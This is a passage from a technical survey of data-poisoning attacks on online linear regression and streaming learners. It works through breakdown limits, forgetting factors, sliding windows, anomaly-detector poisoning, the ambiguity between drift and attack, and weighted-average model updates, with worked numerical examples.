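At a = 0 the response is unchanged, at a = ½ it becomes zero, and at a = 1 it is fully reversed. The attacker's loss is the squared distance between the student's predictions and the target's, plus a penalty proportional to κa². A smaller κ means a stronger attack.

With large batches the long-run outcome takes one line of calculus. If a stays constant, the student settles at (1 − 2a) times the true coefficients. Up to a common factor, the attacker then pays (1 − a)² + κa² per round, which is smallest at

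a = 1/(1 + κ)

At κ = 3 the attacker halves every response, and the student ends with half the true coefficients. At κ = 1 the attacker sets every response to zero, and the student's coefficients are all zero. At κ = ⅓ the student ends with the true coefficients multiplied by −½.

The paper's main result is that when the student's predictions are used only to classify inputs by sign, accuracy drops suddenly from 100% to zero as κ falls below 1. Regression has no such threshold. Its mean squared clean error is 4/(1 + κ)² times that of always predicting zero, and this ratio rises smoothly from 0.25 at κ = 3 to 1 at κ = 1 and 2.25 at κ = ⅓.

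The step size does not appear in the formula and mainly determines how quickly the student gets there. Under a constant attack with a step size of 0.02, the student covers half the distance in about 34 rounds.

Batch size has a stronger effect. When one value of a applies to a whole batch of b examples with Gaussian covariates, a greedy attacker faces an effective penalty of κb/(b + 2). At κ = 1, a student that learns from large batches ends on average at zero, but one that learns from single examples ends at minus half the true coefficients. With single examples, the attacker also needs only half as much alteration on average, 0.25 instead of 0.5, because it can concentrate on the examples that move the model most. If the attacker can choose a separate a for each example, the student is as vulnerable with batches of any size as with single examples. Smaller batches also make the student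 fluctuate more, which makes the collapse in accuracy look less sudden.

This advantage depends on the covariates. On the ±1 stream, every example moves the model equally far, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among examples, and the batch size makes no difference.

If the attacker can reach only a share p of each large batch, the effect is the same as raising κ to κ/p. With κ = 1 and p = 0.4, the student's coefficients are 43% of their true values. But as κ approaches zero, they still become fully reversed, even though 60% of the responses are clean. The attacker does this by setting a = 2.5, which multiplies each response it controls by −4. If a cannot exceed 1, the student keeps at least 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the coefficients' true values, as with least squares on the ±1 stream.

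Greedy attacks in these experiments were almost as efficient as attacks by someone who knew the entire stream, even when examples arrived one at a time. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two greedy attackers weigh the future differently. With a small step size, one altered example barely moves the model, so an attacker who compares the penalty for an alteration with its immediate effect will hardly alter anything. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the harm in the next round by the inverse of the step size, which was 50 in their linear tests, to roughly account for how long the effect will last. An attacker can therefore do well without elaborate planning, given a good estimate of how long alterations affect the model.

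The same pattern appeared in image classifiers, including large pretrained networks in which only the last layer kept learning. None of the learners had a defence.

### One stream, two opposite truths

A defence can't help if two different truths produce the same data. Chen and colleagues give two small examples of this for linear regression.

Suppose the true slope is either R or −R, and there is no noise. Of 1,000 examples, 990 have x = 0 and therefore y = 0. The other ten have x = 1. If the true slope is R and the attacker negates the responses of those ten, the learner sees 990 examples at (0, 0) and ten at (1, −R). It would see the same data if the true slope were −R and nobody attacked.

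Let ŷ be the learner's prediction at x = 1. Its squared clean error is (R − ŷ)² in one case and (R + ŷ)² in the other. The average is R² + ŷ², so the error is at least R² in one of the two cases. Averaged over the whole stream, that is 0.01R² per example, or pR² for a general share p. A model that always predicts zero has exactly this error. By corrupting 1% of the responses, the attacker has made all the learner's information about the slope unusable.

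In this example the attacker has to corrupt exactly the ten informative examples. If the rounds are picked at random, most of those ten will probably stay clean. But the attack works again if the attacker can change covariates. Suppose the true slope is R and the ten rounds picked at random all have x = 0. The attacker turns each into (1, −R). The learner sees ten examples at (1, R) and ten at (1, −R), and a true slope of −R with the mirror-image attack would produce the same data.

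An attacker who corrupts half the examples can defeat any learner, even if the corrupted rounds are chosen at random and the attacker changes only the responses. Suppose half the responses follow one set of coefficients and half follow another. By symmetry, the learner cannot tell from the data which half is genuine, so the breakdown point is one half. Chen and colleagues add that even finding both sets of coefficients, without deciding between them, is computationally hard in general.

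When fewer than half the examples are corrupted, a poor result may be due to the choice of learner. On the ±1 stream with 400 of 1,000 responses reversed, least squares gives a slope of 0.2, while the median of the products xy is 1, the true slope. The median is correct only if fewer than half the examples are corrupted, which the designer has to assume because they can't verify it from the data.

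The order of the examples creates a further problem for online learners. If the attacker can choose which rounds to corrupt and reverses the first 400, an online learner receives only reversed data until round 401, and those rounds are identical to a clean stream with a slope of −1. By the same averaging argument, the total squared clean error over those rounds is at least 400 in one of the two cases. An analyst with the full table could still take the median.

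The table summarises these limits. R is the largest size a true response can have before noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Who picks the rounds | What changes | Share corrupted | Unavoidable squared clean error per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Responses | p, below one half | of order p²σ² |
| Attacker | Responses | p | of order pR² |
| Chance | Responses and covariates | p | of order pR² |
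| Chance | Responses | one half | of order R² |

Against the weakest attacker, noise limits how accurately any learner can estimate the slope. If x is always 1, learning the slope means estimating the average of noisy responses. An attacker who corrupts one response in 100 can make two true averages 0.025σ apart produce exactly the same distribution of observed responses, so no learner can tell them apart, however much data it has. This limit disappears without noise and is harmless when the noise is much smaller than the responses.

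For the attacks with a limit of order pR², an assumption about the covariates can restore a guarantee. Researchers who let an attacker change any share p of the examples, including their covariates, usually assume that the clean covariates are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, or at least from a "4-hypercontractive" distribution. A distribution is 4-hypercontractive if, in every direction v, the average of (v·x)⁴ is at most a constant k times the square of the average of (v·x)². A Gaussian has k = 3 and the ±1 stream has k = 1. A covariate that is 1 in one example out of 100 and 0 in the rest has k = 100.

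The condition limits how much information a few examples can hold. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any fraction p of the examples contributes at most a fraction √(kp) of the total of (v·x)². For p = 1%, this bound is 17% in the Gaussian case, so an attacker who corrupts 1% of the examples leaves most of the information about every direction intact. For the rare covariate the bound is 100%, and the attack in the first example exploits this.

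This protection weakens as p grows. It also requires a well-behaved stream, and in online learning there is often no reason to assume one. Accurate predictions may matter most for a rare covariate, such as an unusual medical condition or an extreme temperature.

Chen and colleagues instead allow any bounded covariates, even ones that an adversary picks round by round, but require that the corrupted rounds are chosen at random and that only responses change. Under these conditions, their algorithm, which chooses weights for many examples jointly, comes within a logarithmic factor of the p²σ² limit in long streams, for any fixed p below one half.

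### Frequent attacks on regularised learners

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask a related question about learners that receive data in batches and can't revisit old ones. Their learner fits each new batch while paying a penalty for moving away from its previous coefficients:

w_t minimises (average loss on batch t) + ½(w − w_{t−1})ᵀH_t(w − w_{t−1})

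The matrix H_t sets how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. If H_t is the accumulated covariance matrix, each batch has a single example, and the loss includes the factor ½, the method is recursive least squares. If H_t is a constant multiple of the identity matrix, the method is normalised least mean squares.

Attacks can be classified along three dimensions. An attack is *frequent* if the number of corrupted batches grows in proportion to the length of the stream T, and *infrequent* if that number stays below a fixed limit. It is *unbounded* if the expected squared size of the change to a batch grows at least in proportion to T, and *bounded* if it grows more slowly. It is *shifted* if the changes have a nonzero mean, given the data the attacker has seen, and *non-shifted* if they only add noise with mean zero.

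| Frequency | Size per attack | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence, with a defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a defence |

Task-to-task verification, the defence for infrequent attacks, compares consecutive updates. The positive results are for linear regression with corrupted responses and clean covariates, and they hold only under further conditions on the data.

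If an attacker reverses a fixed share of the batches, the attack is frequent, bounded and shifted, and falls in the first row. Reversing only a block of 20 batches in an ever longer stream is an infrequent attack. On the ±1 stream, reversal changes the response at each x by −2x, which makes it a shifted attack, but the average response stays at zero, so someone monitoring only that average would not detect it.

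The negative results come from Hu and Duan's Theorem 3.1, which states that there are problems where no choice of H_t can guarantee convergence. Its proof for shifted attacks needs only one coefficient. Let x always be 1, so that y_t = w* + noise, and let the attacker add the same number Δ to every response. The update becomes

w_t = c_t w_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)(y_t + Δ)

where c_t lies between 0 and 1 and grows with H_t. If m_t is the average error of the coefficient after round t, then

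m_T = Δ + (c_1 c_2 ⋯ c_T)(m_0 − Δ)

If the designer lets the product of the c's shrink to zero, the starting point stops affecting the estimate and the learner's error approaches Δ. If the designer keeps the product away from zero, part of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack. With w* = 1 and Δ = −2, the attack is a complete sign reversal, and any learner that would converge to w* without an attack converges to −1 instead.

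For noise with mean zero, the proof relies on the final coefficient being a weighted sum of T responses. If the weights add up to 1, their squares add up to at least 1/T, so attacks whose variance grows in proportion to T leave an error that does not shrink as T increases.

The theorem is less discouraging than it looks in the table. In the proof for shifted attacks, every batch is corrupted, so the learner never sees a clean response. No learner could recover w* from such a stream, since it is identical to a clean stream with the coefficient w* + Δ. The definition of "frequent" also covers an attack on 1% of the batches, but the proof does not. The proof also treats the c's as fixed numbers that do not depend on the responses. Under a 1% attack, a learner with fixed, equal weights would have a final error of 0.01Δ, but one that gives less weight to suspicious responses could do much better.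 Under Huber contamination, the guarantee of Chen and colleagues does not grow with the size of the corrupted responses. Still, no learner can achieve an error of exactly zero against a constant share of shifted responses, because of the p²σ² limit.

### Attack or drift

Hu and Duan describe the shifted attacks in their theorem as statistically indistinguishable from legitimate changes between batches. The earlier stream, in which the slope switches from 1 to −1 for the last 400 examples, shows how much error this ambiguity can cause. Over those 400 rounds, a learner that follows the data has almost no clean error if the relation changed, but a total squared error of about 1,600 if someone reversed the responses. For a learner that keeps its slope at 1, the two results are swapped. A learner that predicts zero has a total of 400 in both cases, and no learner can guarantee a lower total.

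An assumption from outside the data can make it possible to tell a real change from an attack. Suppose the designer knows that an attacker can corrupt at most 20 examples. Once 21 noise-free examples in a row show a slope of −1, at least one of them must be genuine, so the relation has changed. Waiting for this certainty means 21 rounds at a squared error of 4. If the designer instead knows that the true slope can't move by more than 0.01 per round, a sudden jump from 1 to −1 must be an attack. A trusted measurement works even faster. If there is no noise, a single response that the designer has checked independently after round 600 is enough to tell which case applies.

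Drift detectors do not supply this information. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared a drift detector's alarms with the positions of poisoned examples in a classification stream from internet-connected devices. When the attacker flipped labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned example. When the attacker injected noise at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned example for one undefended model, and one of two for the same type of model with adversarial training. An alarm was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a lack of alarms was no evidence that the stream was clean.

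Test accuracy doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. When Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 batches of images, two undefended learners converged more slowly, but their test accuracy on one of the two datasets stayed stable enough to hide the attacks. A sudden change in the coefficients is also ambiguous, because it may come from a corrupted batch or from a clean batch that corrects an already corrupted model.

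*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same difficulty in fraud detection, where the true outcomes arrive late. The signs of poisoning are in the labels that would normally serve as ground truth, and it concludes that such gaps "cannot be resolved through monitoring alone".

A designer who has no firm assumption to rely on can still assign a probability π to genuine drift. The slope with the smallest expected squared error in the last 400 rounds is then 1 − 2π, and that error is 4π(1 − π) per round. If π is 90%, the best slope is −0.8, with an expected error of 0.36. If π is 50%, the best slope is zero, with an expected error of 1. The designer has to choose π from knowledge of the sensors, the users or the process behind the data.

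## Giving recent examples more weight

Designers usually prepare for drift by giving older examples less weight. In doing so, they decide in advance that the learner will treat every lasting change in the data as genuine drift, even if an attack caused it.

With a forgetting factor λ, recursive least squares chooses the coefficients w after round t that minimise

Σ_{s≤t} λ^(t−s) (y_s − w·x_s)² + λ^t a‖w − w_1‖²

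The constant a sets the strength of the pull towards the starting coefficients w_1. This pull fades along with the weight on old examples. *SIFt-RLS* (2024), a control-engineering paper, gives the objective in this form.

The effective memory is the long-run total of the weights, 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 examples at λ = 0.99 and 10 at λ = 0.9. Older examples still have some influence: at λ = 0.99, those more than 100 rounds old hold about 37% of the total weight.

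A sliding window gives the latest n examples a weight of 1 and all older examples a weight of 0. The learner has to keep all n examples so that it can subtract the oldest when a new one arrives.

On the ±1 stream, least mean squares with a step size of 0.01 matched a forgetting factor of 0.99 in the long run, and a similar match holds for every step size γ below 1. Because x² is always 1, the least-mean-squares update becomes

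w_{t+1} = (1 − γ)w_t + γ x_t y_t

The slope is therefore a running average of the products xy, in which each product loses a share γ of its weight per round. This is equivalent to forgetting with λ = 1 − γ, so a step size of γ = 0.05 corresponds to λ = 0.95. With more varied covariates, this equivalence no longer holds, because only recursive least squares adjusts its steps to the directions that the data cover.

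### A block of reversed examples

Suppose the learner has seen a long run of clean examples on the ±1 stream, and then m sign-reversed examples arrive in a row. The clean examples keep a share λ^m of the total weight and the reversed ones hold the rest, so the slope is

λ^m − (1 − λ^m) = 2λ^m − 1

The estimate crosses zero when λ^m falls to one half, which takes 69 reversed examples at λ = 0.99 and 7 at λ = 0.9. Once the clean history is several times the effective memory, its length makes no difference, so at λ = 0.99 an attacker needs 69 reversed examples after either ten thousand clean ones or a million. Without forgetting, the attacker would need as many reversed examples as there were clean ones.

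An attacker's budget therefore has to be compared with the learner's memory, and stating it as a share of the whole stream can be misleading. The table shows how the final slope depends on where the reversed examples fall in the earlier stream, which has 400 reversed examples out of 1,000.

| Position of the 400 reversed examples | No forgetting | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.995 |
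| Evenly spaced | 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| At the end | 0.2 | −0.96 |

Forgetting old examples almost completely removes the effect of corruption at the start of the stream, but it lets corruption at the end almost completely determine the estimate. For the same reason, Wang and Chaudhuri's best attacks on classifiers with a constant step size concentrated on the end of the stream.

A sliding window of n examples has a slope of 1 − 2m/n after m reversed examples, until they fill the window. When comparing windows with forgetting factors, it helps to choose settings that give their slopes the same noise variance. This variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. The sum is 1/n for a window and (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) for a forgetting factor, so λ = 0.99 matches a window of 199. That window's slope crosses zero after 100 reversed examples, compared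 with 69 for the forgetting learner, but after 199 it is exactly −1, while the forgetting learner's slope is still −0.73.

### After the block ends

Once clean examples return, each one multiplies the error in the slope by λ if the learner uses forgetting. Without forgetting, later clean examples can only dilute the reversed ones. If n clean examples came before m reversed ones and k clean examples have come after, the error is 2m/(n + m + k).

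Which learner does better depends on how much clean data came before the corrupted block. In the table, this block has 69 reversed examples, and "recovery" is the number of clean examples needed after it to reduce the error in the slope to 0.1.

| Clean examples before the block | Error after the block, no forgetting | Recovery, no forgetting | Error after the block, λ = 0.99 | Recovery, λ = 0.99 |
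|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 1,211 | 1.22 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 311 | 1.00 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | none needed | 1.00 | 230 |

With a short history, both learners end up with large errors, and the one that forgets recovers about five times as fast. With a long history, the learner that forgets still recovers faster from an error of a given size, but its error is much larger than the other learner's. After 1,000 clean examples, the total squared clean error over the block and the next 1,000 rounds is about 77 with forgetting and 9 without it.

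The ranking changes if the 69 reversed examples come first in the stream. Over the 1,000 clean examples that follow, the total squared clean error is about 260 without forgetting and 124 with it. So forgetting is a reasonable protection against a bad start, such as a sensor that someone wired backwards and later fixed.

With a window of 199 examples instead, the slope is 0.31 after the same block and stays there for the next 130 rounds, because each new clean example replaces an old clean one. The reversed examples then leave one by one, and all of them are gone after 199 clean examples in total.

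### Reversed examples at random positions

Suppose that each example is reversed with probability η, independently of the others. Every product xy then has a mean of 1 − 2η, and so does any average of these products whose weights depend only on age. So the average slope is the same for every λ as for ordinary least squares.

Forgetting does change how much the slope fluctuates. The variance of each product is 4η(1 − η), and the variance of the slope is

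4η(1 − η)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With one example in ten reversed, the average slope is 0.8. The slope's standard deviation is about 0.04 at λ = 0.99 and 0.14 at λ = 0.9, compared with 0.02 for a learner that weights 1,000 examples equally. The expected squared clean error is 0.042 at λ = 0.99 and 0.059 at λ = 0.9. In both cases, 0.04 of the error comes from bias, which no choice of λ would remove. With four examples in ten reversed, the average slope is 0.2 and the standard deviation at λ = 0.9 is 0.22, so the slope often has the wrong sign.

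### Poisoning a running average

In the examples so far, the attacker sends reversed responses regardless of what the model currently predicts. An attacker who watches the model can do better, particularly if the learner rejects examples that look implausible. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the best attack of this kind on a network intrusion detector. The detector keeps an average of past data points, raises an alarm if a new point lies further than a radius r from it, and otherwise includes the new point in the average. To get a particular malicious point accepted, the attacker inserts harmless-looking points that drag the average towards it.

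This is close to a regression problem. If x is always 1, the least-squares coefficient is the average of the responses, and the radius limits the size of the residual.

The best attack places each point at the edge of the accepted region, a distance r from the current average in the direction of the target. If the detector began with n points and remembers everything, the ith attack point moves the average by about r/(n + i). Adding up these steps gives a total displacement, measured in radii, of at most

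ln(1 + i/n)

The number of attack points needed therefore grows exponentially with the distance to the target, as Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006. If the detector's memory stays at n points, each attack point moves the average by r/n, so i points move it i/n radii and the number needed grows only in proportion to the distance. With n = 100, moving the average by five radii takes 500 points with finite memory and at least 14,741 with infinite memory.

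The same calculation applies to the ±1 stream if the learner discards any example with a residual above 0.5. Changing the slope from 1 to −1 then means moving it four radii. An attacker who supplies every example needs 400 of them at λ = 0.99, but about 53,600 against a learner that has 1,000 clean examples and weights all examples equally.

A detector with finite memory has to drop something whenever it adds a point, and Kloft and Laskov compared four rules for what to drop:

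- *Oldest-out* removes the oldest point, which makes the memory a sliding window.
- *Random-out* removes a point at random.
- *Average-out* subtracts one copy of the current average, which is the same as forgetting with λ = 1 − 1/n and needs no stored points.
- *Nearest-out* removes the stored point closest to the new one, in the hope of keeping the memory diverse.

Average-out gives the displacement i/n exactly, and random-out gives it on average. Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out, which is a sliding window, as essentially equivalent to average-out, but it is somewhat worse. Each new point replaces one that lags behind the moving average, so under a sustained attack the average eventually moves at a steady 2r/(n + 1) per point, about twice as fast as with average-out.

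Nearest-out makes the attacker's calculation harder because each new point replaces the stored point closest to it. For each stored point, the attacker must find the best position within the region where that point is the nearest, then choose the replacement that moves the average furthest. In simulations with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 dimensions, this attack still made linear progress. It was faster in higher dimensions, where nearest-out became less secure than average-out. The rule also failed on recorded web traffic, where attacks from 20 classes of exploit succeeded after the attacker inserted at most 35% as many points as the 250 in memory.

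These results let the attacker supply every new point. If the attacker supplies only a random share ν, the average displacement never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

radii, for any memory length. Per round, the attacker moves the average forward by ν/n radii, while the clean points pull it back by (1 − ν)/n of the distance it has already moved. The two effects balance at ν/(1 − ν), which is 0.05 radii for a share of 5% and one full radius for a share of one half. As with random sign reversal, the memory length affects the fluctuations and the speed of the attack but drops out of the limit. The step size likewise dropped out of the long-run result of Margiotta and colleagues for regression.

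The bound assumes that the clean points are independent draws with a constant mean, so it does not cover drift, which is the reason to use a finite memory. It also assumes at first that the detector accepts every clean point. In practice, a displaced detector would begin to reject clean points, giving the attacker a larger share of the accepted points. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops learning and restores a safe state if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The displacement bound then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)). For a 5% attacker share and a 0.5% limit on false alarms, it rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

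According to the theory, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the web traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit requiring 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

### Directions missing from recent data

Forgetting has another weakness, which does not appear with a single covariate. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls it estimator windup. When new examples stop covering some direction, the learner keeps discounting its old evidence about that direction and gets nothing to replace it. Lai and Bernstein's guarantee rules this out by assuming *persistent excitation*, which means that in every run of N consecutive examples, the squared covariates sum to at least some fixed positive amount in every direction.

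Suppose a second covariate is 1 in a long run of examples and then 0 for the next 1,000 rounds. At λ = 0.99, the entry of A for that direction levels off at 100 and then decays to 0.004. An example with x = (0, 1) and a residual of 100 would now move the second coefficient by 99.6. A learner without forgetting that had seen 1,000 examples in that direction would move it by 0.1. With a smaller covariate, x = (0, 0.1), and the same residual, the learner that forgets would move the coefficient by about 700. An attacker who can choose covariates can therefore target such a direction, and one who can't may only have to wait for a rare covariate to appear.

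### The case for forgetting

All this would be a good argument against forgetting if the true coefficients never changed. When they do change, a learner that weights all examples equally can fail without any attacker. Jacobsen and Cutkosky measure the failure by *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with a sequence of coefficients u_1, …, u_T instead of a single fixed choice:

R_T(u_1, …, u_T) = Σ ½(y_t − w_t·x_t)² − Σ ½(y_t − u_t·x_t)²

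Their learner is the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster with a forgetting factor. Its dynamic regret is at most the familiar logarithmic bound, slightly modified, plus

M·P + (d/2M) Σ y_t², where M = λ/(1 − λ)

M is the effective memory minus one. P measures how much the benchmark sequence changes. Each change adds to P the average amount by which the new coefficients fit recent examples worse than the old ones, counting only the examples that the new coefficients fit worse. A long memory increases the effect of these changes, while a short one makes the second term large even if the benchmark stays the same.

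Suppose that the switch is genuine in the stream whose slope changes from 1 to −1 after 600 of 1,000 examples. The new slope is off by 2 on every old example, so P = ½ × 2² = 2. The sum of the two terms reaches its minimum of about 63 at M ≈ 16, or λ ≈ 0.94. Recursive least squares with this forgetting factor does better, with a total loss after the switch of about 17, compared with about 481 without forgetting.

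The best λ depends on P, which nobody knows beforehand. Jacobsen and Cutkosky solve this by running several copies of the learner with different forgetting factors and combining their predictions according to past performance. For one covariate and 1,000 rounds, a grid that doubles M each time has 11 members, one of which predicts a hint supplied in advance. For bounded responses, the combination achieves regret of order d log T or √(dPT), whichever is larger. They prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

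The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise, so it also holds on corrupted streams. But dynamic regret, like ordinary regret, is calculated from the responses the learner receives, even if they are corrupted. If an attacker reversed the last 400 responses, the learner still has low dynamic regret against the benchmark that switches to −1, but in most of those rounds its predictions differ from the uncorrupted responses by nearly 2. Choosing λ by past performance makes this worse, because a block of reversed examples favours the copies with the shortest memory.

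The guarantee is weak when the reversed examples are scattered at random. If 400 of 1,000 examples are reversed, a benchmark that fits every received response has to switch about 480 times. The regret bound against that benchmark exceeds 900, while always predicting zero has a regret of only 500.

Two papers build on this result. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, reach the same optimal rate with a shorter proof, again without limits on the data. Rokhlin and Karapetyants (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Online Regression in RKHS via Discounted VAW*, extend the method to kernel regression, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. They assume limits on the covariates, the responses and the benchmark coefficients, and measure change by the total distance the benchmark moves. For the single switch from 1 to −1, that distance is 2, and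 the main term of their bound is about 89 instead of 63. Neither result separates drift from corruption.

Isolated large residuals may indicate outliers, and persistent ones may indicate drift. *Turning Multipath into Positioning Information* (2026), a paper on locating devices by radio, interprets residuals this way but cautions that systematic sensor error can produce either pattern.

### Windows combined with forgetting

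Recent work on recursive least squares has returned to windows, partly to get rid of old outliers. Stotsky (2025), in *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates*, applies a forgetting factor inside a window of n examples:

Σ_{s=t−n+1}^{t} λ^(t−s) (y_s − w·x_s)²

In each round the learner multiplies A by λ, adds the new example and subtracts the one that leaves, whose weight is by then λ^n. Handling the addition and subtraction together keeps the arithmetic at order d² per round. Reducing either λ or n shortens the memory, which gives faster tracking but more sensitivity to noise. A shorter memory also makes the covariates in it more likely to be nearly redundant, so that small errors in the data or the arithmetic have large effects on the coefficients.

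*RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (Stotsky, 2025) argues that a window is inherently more robust to isolated anomalies than ordinary forgetting, because forgetting never discards an outlier completely. The outlier's weight indeed never reaches zero, but its remaining influence becomes tiny. At λ = 0.99, the single response of 101 that first moved the slope by 1 causes an error of only 0.007 after 500 more examples.

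The cut-off does not reduce the total damage either. If p_k is the weight of an example of age k, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, an outlier of size 100 causes an error of 100p_k when it reaches age k. The total squared clean error is therefore 10,000 Σ p_k², and Σ p_k² also determines how much random noise affects the learner. Any two age-based schemes that are equally sensitive to noise therefore have the same total squared error from an outlier on this stream. For λ = 0.99 and a window of 199 examples, that total is about 50. Forgetting concentrates the damage in the first rounds after the outlier, while the window spreads it evenly over 199 rounds and then ends it. A window may still be the better choice if small errors are harmless but a lasting trace of the outlier would be harmful.

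The second paper also divides the window into segments. The weights are high for the newest examples and fall quickly as the examples get older, then drop sharply to a long tail of low weights that fall slowly. The tail keeps enough varied data in the fit to stabilise it. With a 400-day window on daily temperatures from Stockholm, this profile approximated the measurements much more closely than a plain forgetting factor of 0.99.

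Neither paper tests an attack. The first models the signal as a fixed sum of waves with no noise term, and the second adds Gaussian noise with mean zero that is unrelated to the covariates. An adversary need not satisfy either assumption. With the settings from the Stockholm test, the two newest examples carry about 19% of the total weight. On the ±1 stream, reversing those two would move the slope from 1 to 0.61, compared with 0.96 for the plain forgetting factor.

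## Weighting the existing model against each new batch

A forgetting factor can only favour new data over old. Some designers want the opposite, for instance when experts have checked the historical data but anyone can submit new examples. OLR-WA, short for online regression with weighted average, lets the user favour either by setting a weight W_base for the existing model and a weight W_inc for each new batch. Abu-Shaira and Speegle introduced the method for one or two covariates in *Online Linear Regression Based on Weighted Average* (2023), and Abu-Shaira and colleagues extended it to any number.

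### Averaging two planes

The method treats a linear model as a geometric object: a line if there is one covariate, a plane if there are two, and a hyperplane if there are more. A point on the plane and a normal vector, which is an arrow perpendicular to the plane, are enough to define it. OLR-WA works as follows:

1. It fits ordinary least squares to an initial set of examples, typically the first tenth of the data. This is the base model.
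2. When a batch arrives, it fits a separate least-squares model to that batch alone. The batch needs at least as many examples as there are covariates, and the experiments with many covariates used five times as many.
3. It scales the normal vectors of both planes to length 1 and averages them with the weights W_base and W_inc.
4. It finds a point where the two planes intersect and draws a new plane through it, perpendicular to the averaged normal. If the planes are parallel, it uses a weighted midpoint between them.
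5. It repeats the averaging with the base normal pointing the other way, which gives a second candidate.
6. It keeps the candidate with the smaller mean squared error on the new batch combined with artificial points generated from the base model. This candidate becomes the new base model, and the batch can be discarded.

The geometry reduces to a simple formula. The plane y = m·x + b has the normal vector (m, −1), whose length is s = √(1 + ‖m‖²). The two models make the same prediction wherever their planes intersect, so any plane through the intersection is a mixture of the two. The first candidate therefore predicts

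θ · (base prediction) + (1 − θ) · (batch prediction), where θ = (W_base/s_base) / (W_base/s_base + W_inc/s_inc)

The second candidate uses the same formula with −W_base in place of W_base, so its predictions lie outside the range between the two models' predictions. It fits both the new batch and the generated points worse than the first candidate does, apart from sampling error in the generated points. Step 6 therefore matters only if the software has written the two normals with opposite orientations. Abu-Shaira and Shi omit the second candidate from their later version, with little loss. Neither version checks whether the batch is genuine when choosing the plane.

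### Dependence on the units of the response

Averaging unit normals gives a different result from averaging coefficients. Suppose the base model has a slope of 10, the batch has a slope of 0, and the weights are equal. Averaging the coefficients gives a slope of 5. Before scaling to unit length, the two normals have lengths of 10.05 and 1, so θ is only 0.09 and averaging the unit normals gives a slope of about 0.9. Geometrically, the new line bisects the angle between the two original lines.

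The result depends on the units of the response. If the response is a price in euros, recording it in units of ten euros changes the slopes to 1 and 0. Their combined slope is 0.414, or 4.14 in the original units. With units of a hundred euros, the combined slope is 4.99 in the original units, close to the ordinary average.

Abu-Shaira and Shi argue for scaling the normals to length 1 because a longer normal would otherwise have more influence. But dividing each normal by its length gives steeper models less weight in the final prediction. Scaling each normal so that its entry for the response is −1 would instead give the ordinary average of the coefficients, regardless of the units.

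The weighting affects how the learner reacts to corruption. The table gives the number of corrupted batches an attacker needs, assuming one covariate, no noise, and weights of 20 to 1 in favour of the existing model.

| Attack | Ordinary averaging | Unit normals, true slope 1 | Unit normals, true slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses set to zero, until the slope has halved | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| All responses reversed, until the slope crosses zero | 15 | 18 | 48 |

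When the true slope is 10, the flat batches have much more than 1/21 of the effective weight, and the first one alone lowers the slope to 6.7. Reversed batches don't get this extra weight because they are as steep as the original model. As they flatten the model, its effective weight grows, so each new reversed batch changes the slope less. Rescaling the response can therefore make the same learner more resistant to one attack and less resistant to the other, even if W_base and W_inc stay the same.

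Unit normals limit the effect of a batch with an extreme slope. At a weighting of 20 to 1, no single batch can tilt the line by more than 2.9 degrees, so a slope of 1 cannot fall below 0.90 in one step. Unit normals do not limit changes to the intercept. If an attacker adds 1,000 to every response in a batch, the batch's line is parallel to the model's, and the weighted midpoint raises every prediction by 1,000/21, or about 48.

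### Declared trust

Abu-Shaira and Speegle distinguish three ways to set the weights. *Time-based* weights favour the new batch, for example with W_inc = 2 and W_base = 0.1. *Confidence-based* weights favour the existing model, for example with W_inc = 0.1 and W_base = 2. *Fixed* weights give equal weight either to the two models at every step or to every example. In the second case, W_base grows as the existing model incorporates more data.

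The first two settings are more alike than their names suggest. Under ordinary averaging with weights of 20 to 1 for the existing model, each batch multiplies the original model's share by 20/21. This is exponential forgetting with a factor of 0.952, applied per batch instead of per example. After 14 reversed batches the original model still has 50.5% of the weight, and after 15 it has 48.1%. With batches of ten examples, an attacker therefore needs 150 reversed examples to push the slope past zero, whether the original model was trained on a hundred examples or a million.

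Abu-Shaira and Shi write the weight on each new batch as α = W_inc/(W_base + W_inc). They argue that the learner converges because the starting model's share after t batches, (1 − α)ᵗ, shrinks to zero for any fixed α above zero. They present this as a strength, since the learner eventually adopts a new pattern. But by the same argument, a persistent attack eventually succeeds. Even at α = 0.005, which weights the existing model 199 to 1 over each new batch, ordinary averaging crosses zero after only 139 reversed batches.

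Counting every example equally avoids this problem because the existing model's weight keeps growing. On the ±1 stream with ordinary averaging, equal weighting gives the same slope as least squares on all the data, and the attacker again needs as many reversed examples as there were clean ones.

Weighting can protect the initial model only if that model is sound. As with forgetting, no choice of weights helps when corruption is spread evenly through the stream, because the initial model is then as biased as every later batch.

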